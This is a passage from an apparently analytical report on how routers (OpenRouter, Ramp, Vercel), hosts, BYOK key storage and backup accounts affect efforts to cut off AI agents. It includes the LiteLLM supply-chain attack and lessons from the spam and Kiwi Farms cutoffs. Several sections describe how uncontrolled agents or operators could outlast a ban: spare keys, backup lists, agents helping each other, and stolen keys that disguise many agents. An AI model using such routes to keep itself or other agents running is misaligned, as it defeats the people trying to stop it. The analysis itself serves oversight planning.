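Once OpenRouter switches to shared capacity, the host again receives only a hashed label, or no label. OpenRouter's page on user tracking doesn't mention BYOK, so it is unclear whether requests under a customer's own key carry the same label.

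If they do, the host could have recorded the label next to the customer's name while the key still worked, which would have weakened the customer's pseudonymity. After revoking the key, the host could also block the label, and the customer would lose that host under shared capacity too.

If an agent's refused request and its retry don't carry the same label, the host would have to compare the requests themselves. The two arrive moments apart and may share 100,000 tokens of history, so a match would be convincing. But a host that rejects bad keys before reading any text, and keeps no earlier prompts, would have nothing to compare. The case in *AI Gateway* suggests labels can differ between the two attempts. OpenAI would presumably have rejected the overlong label a second time, so Vercel must have shortened, replaced or dropped it.

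A host can also ask OpenRouter for help. BYOK makes the host's complaint much more precise because the host can report which key the abuser used, and OpenRouter could probably look up the account that stored it.

The same lookup could link agents run by one operator. Suppose an operator spreads 50 agents over ten OpenRouter accounts but stores the same host key in all ten. The host sees one customer, and OpenRouter could discover that the ten accounts belong together. If the host revoked the key, all ten accounts would lose it, although by default the agents would continue on shared capacity. Using a different host key for each account would prevent OpenRouter from linking the accounts by key, but the operator would need to create more keys, and the host could still link keys from the same host account.

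### When OpenRouter closes the account

If OpenRouter closes a customer's account, requests made with the customer's own host keys stop working, as do those on shared capacity, because both pass through OpenRouter. The closure doesn't affect the customer's account with the host.

| Event | Requests through OpenRouter | The customer's key at the host |
|---|---|---|
| The host revokes the key | Continue on shared capacity by default | Stops working |
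| OpenRouter closes the account | Stop | Still works |
| Both | Stop | Stops working |

In the middle case, the operator can still call the host directly with the same key, but the agent may not be able to. If its program has only the OpenRouter key, the agent stops at the next step and can't resume until someone gives it the host key and the host's address. An operator who has lost control of an agent can therefore stop it by deleting its OpenRouter key, and keep using the host account for other programs. This works only if the agent hasn't found a copy of the host key elsewhere.

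If both companies act, the operator can still use any keys from other hosts. Suppose each host independently has the earlier 50 percent chance of refusing the operator. After OpenRouter closed the account, an operator with a key at one host would have a 50 percent chance of having no working key, and an operator with keys at three hosts would have a 12.5 percent chance. An operator without BYOK or any other host account would have no working key and would need to open a new account.

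The router's and the host's decisions to cut off a customer may not be independent, because either company could warn the other. To ban a customer, the host has to block the whole account, because the customer can replace a revoked key.

OpenRouter can also leave an account open but place it under what its guide calls a "forced content-screening restriction". BYOK lets customers with a Vertex key send Gemini, Google's closed model, the address of a private file in Google's cloud. Google then fetches the file, and OpenRouter never sees its contents. OpenRouter rejects such requests from restricted accounts because it can't screen the file.

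BYOK therefore divides control between the host and OpenRouter. The host has its customer's account and payment details and sees the requests that arrive under the customer's key. OpenRouter sees which other hosts and models the customer uses through it, and can block every request the customer sends that way. If only the host bans the customer, little changes for an agent that uses an open-weight model with the default settings, but a ban by OpenRouter alone stops the agent until its operator connects it directly to a host.

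### How other routers treat a refused key

Ramp, which makes software for managing business expenses, released its router the day Stripe announced the OpenRouter deal, according to The Stack's *First Stripe, now Ramp joins the AI model routing business*. Customers can bring keys for only three companies (OpenAI, Fireworks and xAI), with one key for each, and Ramp charges nothing for requests made with those keys.

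Fireworks hosts open-weight models, including V4 Flash. If it revoked a customer's key, Ramp would by default resend the customer's request to Fireworks under Ramp's own key. OpenRouter might try another host first, but Ramp's second attempt always goes to the host that refused the first. Ramp doesn't automatically disable invalid keys, so it would try the revoked key again on every request until the customer replaced or removed it.

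Customers can turn off Ramp's use of its shared key, in which case Ramp follows its ordinary rules for moving to the next model on the customer's list. Ramp's *Add fallbacks* lists the triggers as rate limits, server errors, network failures, timeouts and streams that fail before they start. Refused credentials aren't among them, so a revoked key would probably end the request even if the customer had listed other models. With OpenRouter's comparable setting, the router skips the host that refuses the key and tries the others.

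Cloudflare's gateway returns a 401 error when a host rejects a customer's stored key, and Cloudflare advises the customer to check the key with the host. A customer whose key has been revoked therefore learns of it from the error.

Vercel requires customers who bring their own keys to have bought credits and to keep a positive balance. If they turn off fallback to Vercel's keys, it charges them a fee on each request made with their own keys. This gives customers a financial reason to leave fallback on, and leaving it on makes a host's ban less effective.

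### The risk of storing many customers' keys

OpenRouter can disable a stolen OpenRouter key, which works nowhere else. But a thief with a customer's host key can use it directly with the host, so closing an OpenRouter account wouldn't stop them. The customer or the host would have to revoke the key.

If 1 percent of OpenRouter's 10 million customers each stored one host key, a single break-in could expose 100,000 keys. Encryption protects the keys if someone copies the database. But OpenRouter has to decrypt a key to use it, so an intruder who controlled the running service might be able to read keys as requests came through.

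Some keys also give access to more than a model. For Amazon's service, OpenRouter recommends creating a separate user with limited permissions. Sending large batches of requests on Vertex by default requires a key that can read, create and delete stored files throughout the customer's Google Cloud project. Someone who stole that key could take or destroy data unrelated to AI. Customers can reduce the risk by setting up the storage themselves and limiting the key's file access to one storage area.

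Stolen keys would be useful to someone running harmful agents, because a thousand agents using a thousand stolen keys would look to the hosts like a thousand established customers, each with a plausible name and payment record. If OpenRouter discovered the theft, it could use its records to tell each host which keys to revoke, so the hosts wouldn't have to find the agents one by one.

Central storage has advantages too. Cloudflare's *BYOK (Store Keys)* argues that it limits the exposure of keys and makes them easier to replace, because customers no longer include them in every request. A company with 50 programs might otherwise keep 50 copies of a host key, any of which could leak. If a router stores the key, the company can give each program its own router key and replace the host key in one place. OpenRouter also lets customers restrict which of their OpenRouter keys and which staff may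 use each host key.

The practice is spreading to the hosts. Fireworks' *Provider Keys (Bring Your Own)* describes FireRouter, a service that stores customers' keys for other companies' models. A customer may therefore have the same key stored at several companies, and a theft from any of them would expose it. Revoking the key at the company that issued it makes every copy useless.

This is also the safest step for a customer whose router account has closed. OpenRouter's BYOK guide doesn't specify what happens to stored host keys at that point. Large customers can ask OpenRouter after their contract ends to return or destroy confidential information within seven days, apart from routine backups. The contract defines confidential information to include all data the customer has provided.

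A customer who lost money through stolen host keys might recover little from the router. OpenRouter limits its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer paid it over the previous 12 months, although some jurisdictions may not allow this limit. A customer who used mainly BYOK and stayed within the free allowance would have paid OpenRouter very little, so the limit could be $100 even if a thief had run up a bill of thousands of dollars at the host.

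## Direct accounts, self-run gateways and other routers

A customer whose OpenRouter account is closed can still use an open-weight model through any other company that will serve them. The four main ways of doing this differ in who can refuse the customer.

| Route | Who can refuse service | What the customer must set up | What the customer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct account with a host | That host | An account, a payment method and a key at the host | Automatic fallback to other hosts |
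| Gateway software run by the customer | Each host behind it, separately | The same at every host, plus a machine for the software | The single bill and balance, and OpenRouter's live data on hosts |
| Agent program with its own backup list | Each service on the list | An account and a key at each service | The single bill and balance |
| Another managed router | That router, and the hosts behind it | One new account and balance | Settings at the old router, and perhaps some hosts |

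A customer with enough hardware can also download the weights and run the model without using a host or router, but V4 Flash is far too large for an ordinary computer.

### Buying directly from a host

A customer with a direct account sends requests straight to the host, so a router can't cut off that access by closing the customer's router account. The host is then the only seller that can refuse the customer, and it knows whose requests it is serving.

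Direct access can also be cheaper for heavy users of a single model, because a direct contract avoids OpenRouter's fee on credit purchases (一色, 2026, *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと*). The fee is roughly 5 percent, so a customer who spends $1,000 a month would save about $50.

The drawback of direct accounts is that a developer has to manage separate keys, billing formats and failover rules for each seller (Au, 2026, *Stripe buys OpenRouter, Nvidia buys Hugging Face*). The developer also loses a router that measures every host's speed, uptime and tool calls and moves requests accordingly. A customer with one direct account might not discover that the host handles tool calls badly until tasks fail.

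The July version of V4 Flash had 32 hosts in September, so a customer who wanted to rebuild OpenRouter's whole pool would need 32 accounts. If each account took 15 minutes to open and required a $10 deposit, all 32 would take eight hours and $320 in deposits, while five would take 75 minutes and $50. If each host independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing, as assumed earlier, all five would refuse about 3 percent of the time. A few accounts therefore give most of the protection of the full pool, unless the hosts act on a common decision.

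### Why the technical switch is small

Most of these services accept the request format that OpenAI designed for its own models, so a developer can usually move a program from one service to another by changing the address, the key and perhaps the model's name. OpenRouter says that programs built with OpenAI's software work with its service once the developer changes the address. European Alternatives, a directory of European online services, describes the same change for developers moving from an OpenRouter-style service to EUrouter, a router in Amsterdam.

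Companies are also developing Open Responses, a shared standard that isn't tied to any one seller. Its launch partners include OpenRouter, Hugging Face and makers of software for running models locally. Willison calls it "the standardization effort I've most wanted" for language models.

According to Hugging Face's *Inference Providers*, hosts still have their own requirements and response formats, which its service and client software handle for the user. A developer who calls several hosts directly may have to handle these differences. Nous Research's *Provider Runtime Resolution*, a technical guide to Hermes Agent, gives two examples. Services return a model's reasoning in several structures, so Hermes converts them to one. OpenAI's Codex service can also reject encrypted reasoning left over from an earlier session, in which case Hermes removes it and sends the request again. Once a developer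 has fixed such problems, later switches between hosts need little work.

Each seller has its own accounts. A balance at OpenRouter can't be spent at Fireworks, and a new seller can set its own conditions and ask its own questions about a customer's identity, though it may ask few. OpenRouter accepts a first payment of $5. The rival router Blackmagic AI (2026) advertises a $10 minimum and a first request within minutes of signing up. A company that buys through a formal contract, or a person asked for documents by a host, may wait much longer.

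Sellers can make extra accounts more expensive, but that may not stop people from getting them. Google (2015) studied how criminals register accounts in bulk and used the findings to raise the black-market price of Google accounts by 30 to 40 percent. If an account at a host cost $1 on such a market, the increase would be 30 to 40 cents, about the price of 20 to 27 agent steps on V4 Flash. An operator who can afford to run an agent could easily pay that. Identity checks would be a bigger obstacle, but they would also burden every honest customer.

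### Accounts opened before and after the cutoff

An agent that already has a second account can switch to it as soon as the first one fails. Its program needs the second account's key and address, and an instruction to use them. If both services offer the same model, the agent may lose only the time taken by one refused request.

An agent that loses its only account can't plan how to get another, because it no longer has a model. Somebody else has to open a new account, pay for it and put the new key into the program before the agent can continue.

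Suppose an agent takes one step every ten seconds and its router closes its account overnight. With a second account ready, the agent loses about one step. Without one, if the operator notices eight hours later and opens a new account immediately, the agent loses 2,880 steps. If the operator has lost control of the agent or abandoned it, it may never regain access.

A group of agents is harder to stop if even one member has another account, because that agent can still act and could in principle help the others. The operator could also give all the agents the same spare key from a second company in advance, but that company could then cut off the whole group by refusing that key.

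Some buyers instead use resellers of pooled credentials, but they lose access when a company closes the accounts those credentials belong to. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) describes this market.

### Agent programs with a backup list

Hermes Agent, for example, lets an operator prepare for a refusal by listing services and models to try in order. The program moves to a backup immediately after a 401 or 403 error. Nous Research lists more than 20 services that it can use, including OpenRouter, Vercel's router, several model developers that sell access directly, and LM Studio, which runs models on the user's own computer. The operator can add any other service that accepts OpenAI's request format.

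Each service on the list can separately refuse the operator. Hermes sends each key only to the service that issued it, so a backup service doesn't learn the operator's OpenRouter key, but that service may still recognise the operator by a name, a payment card or the text of the requests.

It isn't clear how many backups Hermes tries after one failure. Nous Research describes a list of backups tried in order, but also a setting that prevents Hermes from switching more than once. If that setting applies to the whole list, a refusal by the first backup would stop Hermes even if the third would have accepted the request.

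The program also protects a main agent better than its subagents. A main agent can create subagents to do parts of its work, and they use the same service but don't receive its backup list. If a router closed the account while ten subagents were working, only the main agent could switch to a backup, so the operator could lose most of the group's work in progress despite having a good backup list. Scheduled tasks have the same weakness if the operator has tied them to a particular service.

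### Gateways that users run themselves

A company that runs LiteLLM, the free gateway software, keeps its host keys on its own machines, but each host can still revoke the key it issued. OpenRouter recommends LiteLLM to customers who need to run the gateway themselves or inspect how it works.

The company must open and fund the host accounts, maintain the software and decide when to move requests. It also has to protect the keys, and an attack in March 2026 showed how hard that can be.

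On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack, found in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that these versions stole credentials and spread to clusters of machines. According to *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its code.

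Accounts differ on how long people could install these versions. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, put it at about 40 minutes in *Security Townhall Updates* and date the first upload to 10:39 UTC. But Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48 and PyPI blocked downloads at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. The longer period is more plausible, because FutureSearch had not yet discovered the attack 40 minutes after the first upload.

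The discovery was partly luck, because the malicious code accidentally started so many copies of itself that it crashed a machine at FutureSearch. The attackers then flooded the public discussion of the problem with automated messages and used a maintainer's account to close the discussion.

NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) reports 95 million downloads of LiteLLM in the previous month, or about 130,000 an hour. That rate gives about 88,000 downloads in 40 minutes and nearly 400,000 in three hours. These figures overstate the number of victims, because they include every version and one company's systems may download the software many times a day.

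Customers who used LiteLLM's official packaged copy of the gateway were safe, according to a company statement quoted by METU, a Turkish university, in *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. That copy specifies the exact version of each component, so it didn't pick up the malicious release. LiteLLM stopped publishing new versions while it reviewed its security. Its *Security Update* (2026) records a clean release on 30 March, built with a new process that keeps the release stages more separate.

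The attack posed a different risk from a router closing an account. LiteLLM stopped releases, but that didn't disable copies already installed. However, a thief who took the keys from a gateway connected to ten hosts could use all ten accounts, and the owner would have to replace the key at each host. A self-run gateway therefore protects its owner if one company refuses service, but the owner has to keep the keys for every host safe.

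### Other routers and the routes they share

A customer who loses an OpenRouter account can get most of the same features from a competing router, including a single balance and automatic fallback. European Alternatives describes four such companies. Cortecs, in Vienna, chooses hosts by price or speed and lets customers restrict requests to companies established in the European Union. Melious, in Saarbrücken, offers more than 60 open-weight models and uses only hosts in Europe. EUrouter offers more than 100 models. LLMrouter.eu, in Munich, offers a gateway that organisations can also run on their own machines.

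Each of these companies can also close a customer's account. Blackmagic AI advertises "a single point of revocation" as protection for customers whose keys leak. A customer who moves from OpenRouter to a rival therefore still depends on one company for access to all its hosts.

Two routers give a customer independent routes only if neither depends on the other. Hugging Face's language model service switched to OpenRouter's router in November, so it is no longer independent of OpenRouter. Hugging Face's own router had 18 partners, covering language models, images and other tasks, while OpenRouter's has more than 80 hosts, according to Hanouti and colleagues.

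The change should make Hugging Face's service more reliable on an ordinary day. らぼまる's *Hugging Face、OpenRouterと連携 オープンウェイト運用強化* (2026), a Japanese news item that quotes the announcement, reports that, by OpenRouter's measurements, the new routing cut capacity errors by 46 percent and the wait for the first token by 16.9 percent. Users can keep their Hugging Face tokens (API keys) and their existing code.

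Using one router behind both services removes the backup during outages. Two independent routers that are each down for about 43 minutes a month, as in the earlier illustration, would be down at the same time for only about 2.6 seconds a month. If both services relied on one such router, language model requests to both would stop for at least 43 minutes a month.

Unlike an outage, a ban on a customer's own OpenRouter account may leave their Hugging Face token working, because Hugging Face has a separate relationship with the customer. OpenRouter could stop that customer's requests only if it recognised them among Hugging Face's traffic or persuaded Hugging Face to act. Refusing Hugging Face itself would cut off all of Hugging Face's language model users.

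| Backup for an OpenRouter account | If all of OpenRouter fails | If OpenRouter closes only the customer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Another model in the same OpenRouter account | Stops | Stops |
| Hugging Face's language model service | Stops | Probably still works |
| A router with its own host accounts | Still works | Still works |
| A direct account with a host | Still works | Still works |

The last column assumes that OpenRouter doesn't share its decision with the other companies. OpenRouter would need Hugging Face's cooperation to extend most bans, and the two have different owners. Au reports that soon after Stripe announced the OpenRouter deal, Nvidia, which makes AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion.

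Hugging Face users could once reach a host through the service with their own key from that host. When the host Baseten joined in August 2026, Hugging Face explained that requests with a customer's own key went directly to the host. When another host, Scaleway, joined, Hugging Face explained that the host billed the customer for such requests. If those requests now pass through OpenRouter too, customers who thought they had direct access no longer have it. Saving the key in a separate program that calls the host itself would avoid this problem.

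Hugging Face is the clearest case of one router selling access through another. It can be hard to tell whether smaller routers do the same. Blackmagic AI lists 13 providers, including DeepSeek and Qwen, but these are names of models or their developers, and many companies can run open-weight models. The press release says Blackmagic AI holds the keys to its suppliers but doesn't identify the company that runs each model. A customer would need that information to know whether Blackmagic AI was an independent backup.

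Different routers can also use the same hosts. EUrouter uses OVHcloud and Scaleway, which were both Hugging Face partners, as well as European regions of Amazon's and Microsoft's services. If Scaleway failed, every router that used it would lose that host. A ban would spread less easily from one router to another, because Scaleway would see each router as a different customer.

A backup can depend on the same account as the service it is meant to replace. 一色 uses OpenRouter's free models to translate paper titles for a news tool. If these are unavailable, the tool tries a free service from the Japanese company Sakura Internet, and then OpenRouter's paid models. Closing the OpenRouter account would remove two of the three options, leaving only the Sakura service.

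Accounts at separate companies may also depend on one payment card. If the bank blocks the card, the customer can't refill any of the balances. The agents can keep using each account until its balance runs out, so the cutoff takes effect at different times at different companies.

### What happened when banks dropped spam merchants

Research on spam offers evidence about when cutting off a middleman is worthwhile. Around 2010, many spammers worked for affiliate programs, which ran online shops for products such as counterfeit drugs and software. The programs took the payments, supplied the goods and paid the spammers a commission. Each program needed a bank willing to process its card sales.

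*Show Me the Money*, by Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, describes a 2011 study that examined 969 million spam emails, identified the programs behind the advertised shops and made several purchases from each. The payments showed which banks the programs used. Three banks handled payments for the shops advertised in more than 95 percent of the emails.

In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 affiliate programs and their banks for two years. During that time, brand owners began to buy counterfeit products and report them to the card networks. The network identified the bank and asked it to fix the problem or face fines. McCoy and colleagues combined their own purchases with information about these complaints to see how the programs responded.

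The effect was much stronger than earlier efforts to block individual websites would suggest. A focused campaign ended much of the online trade in counterfeit software paid for by card. Less careful action against drug sellers also closed some programs, while others switched to riskier payment methods and turned fewer orders into sales.

The difficulty of finding a replacement explains the difference. A spammer could replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars. Replacing a bank could take weeks, and the old bank might keep the money it had held back. Banks often held back 10 percent of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines, which would put roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at risk for a program with sales of $1 million a month.

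*Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found a similar effect on paid services that flood websites with traffic. Action against their payment accounts limited what the services could do and made accepting payments riskier.

An account with a model host is easier to replace than a spammer's bank, and in that respect is more like a web address. The customer may need to deposit only $5 or $10, and dozens of hosts may sell the same model. Hosts also have less reason than banks to be selective. A spammer's bank was liable for disputed payments, while a host that takes payment in advance loses little money on a harmful customer unless the payment is fraudulent.

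The banks also answered to the card networks, which could fine them or stop them from serving merchants. No company has that power over all the hosts of an open-weight model. OpenRouter can remove a host from its own service, as it did with Novita, but the host can still sell directly. Detailed identity checks, large deposits or penalties for serving banned customers would make an account harder to replace. They would also make the spam research a better guide to how long a cutoff might last.

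Part of the method does carry over. The researchers bought something from a shop to find out which bank served it, and *Who Owns This Agent?* similarly proposes planting a distinctive phrase to find out which vendor account an agent uses. Both methods link visible harm to an account that a company can close.

### How Kiwi Farms came back

Kiwi Farms was the largest and longest-running forum for organising online harassment. In August 2022, after members made a false report that sent police to her home, a Canadian transgender activist began a campaign to persuade technology companies to stop serving the forum. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) measured the results using the forum's entire public history, about 10.1 million posts by 59,000 active users, as well as messages from its Telegram channels and estimates of web traffic.

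The forum needed companies to host it, carry its traffic and protect it from attacks that flood a site with requests. These companies withdrew one after another:

| Date in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Cloudflare stopped protecting the forum, and activity fell by about 20 percent |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, a Russian replacement, also withdrew |
| 15 September | DiamWall, the next replacement, withdrew |
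| 19–26 September | The forum was completely offline |
| 23–29 October | The forum was offline again after the network company Zayo and others blocked it |
| 30 October | The forum returned and remained mostly stable for the rest of the year |

The complete shutdowns lasted 15 days in total, about one-eighth of the time from Cloudflare's withdrawal to the end of the year. The forum returned, but the pressure had cut its posts, active users and traffic to about half their earlier levels.

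The forum's operator kept a full copy of the site and could restore it whenever a new company agreed to help. He also set up his own protection against attacks and moved the site to a hosting company he had founded. An agent's operator similarly keeps the program, files and history after losing a host. Running the model on the operator's own hardware would be like founding a hosting company, but it would cost far more than opening another account.

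An earlier move was even easier because the forum had notice. In 2021, its domain registrar gave it 14 days to find a replacement, and the forum continued without disruption. A warning period protects a router's innocent customers in the same way, but it also gives a harmful operator time to obtain a replacement account before the cutoff.

About half of Kiwi Farms' core members stayed, compared with 13 percent of casual users. The core members made up 9 percent of users but had written about 80 percent of the posts. If a router cut off agents run by many different people, casual operators might similarly give up while determined ones opened new accounts. This wouldn't apply to a thousand copies run by one operator, who could restore them all with one decision.

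The campaign also had an advantage that hosts would lack, because anyone could see that Kiwi Farms had returned and find out which companies were helping it. An agent that moves to another host has no public address, and the new host may not know that another company refused its operator. Even with a visible target, the campaign faded. Twitter posts about it fell from a peak of nearly 900 a day to almost none within weeks, while the forum's operator kept working to bring the site back.

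Vu and colleagues conclude that court orders against one service provider after another are unlikely to work unless authorities can also stop the people who maintain the site. The operator usually maintains a rented agent. If the operator has disappeared, nobody is left to open accounts, find new hosts or restore the agent's keys, so a cutoff could last much longer than it did for Kiwi Farms. The cutoff could still fail if somebody had already given the agent a working backup.
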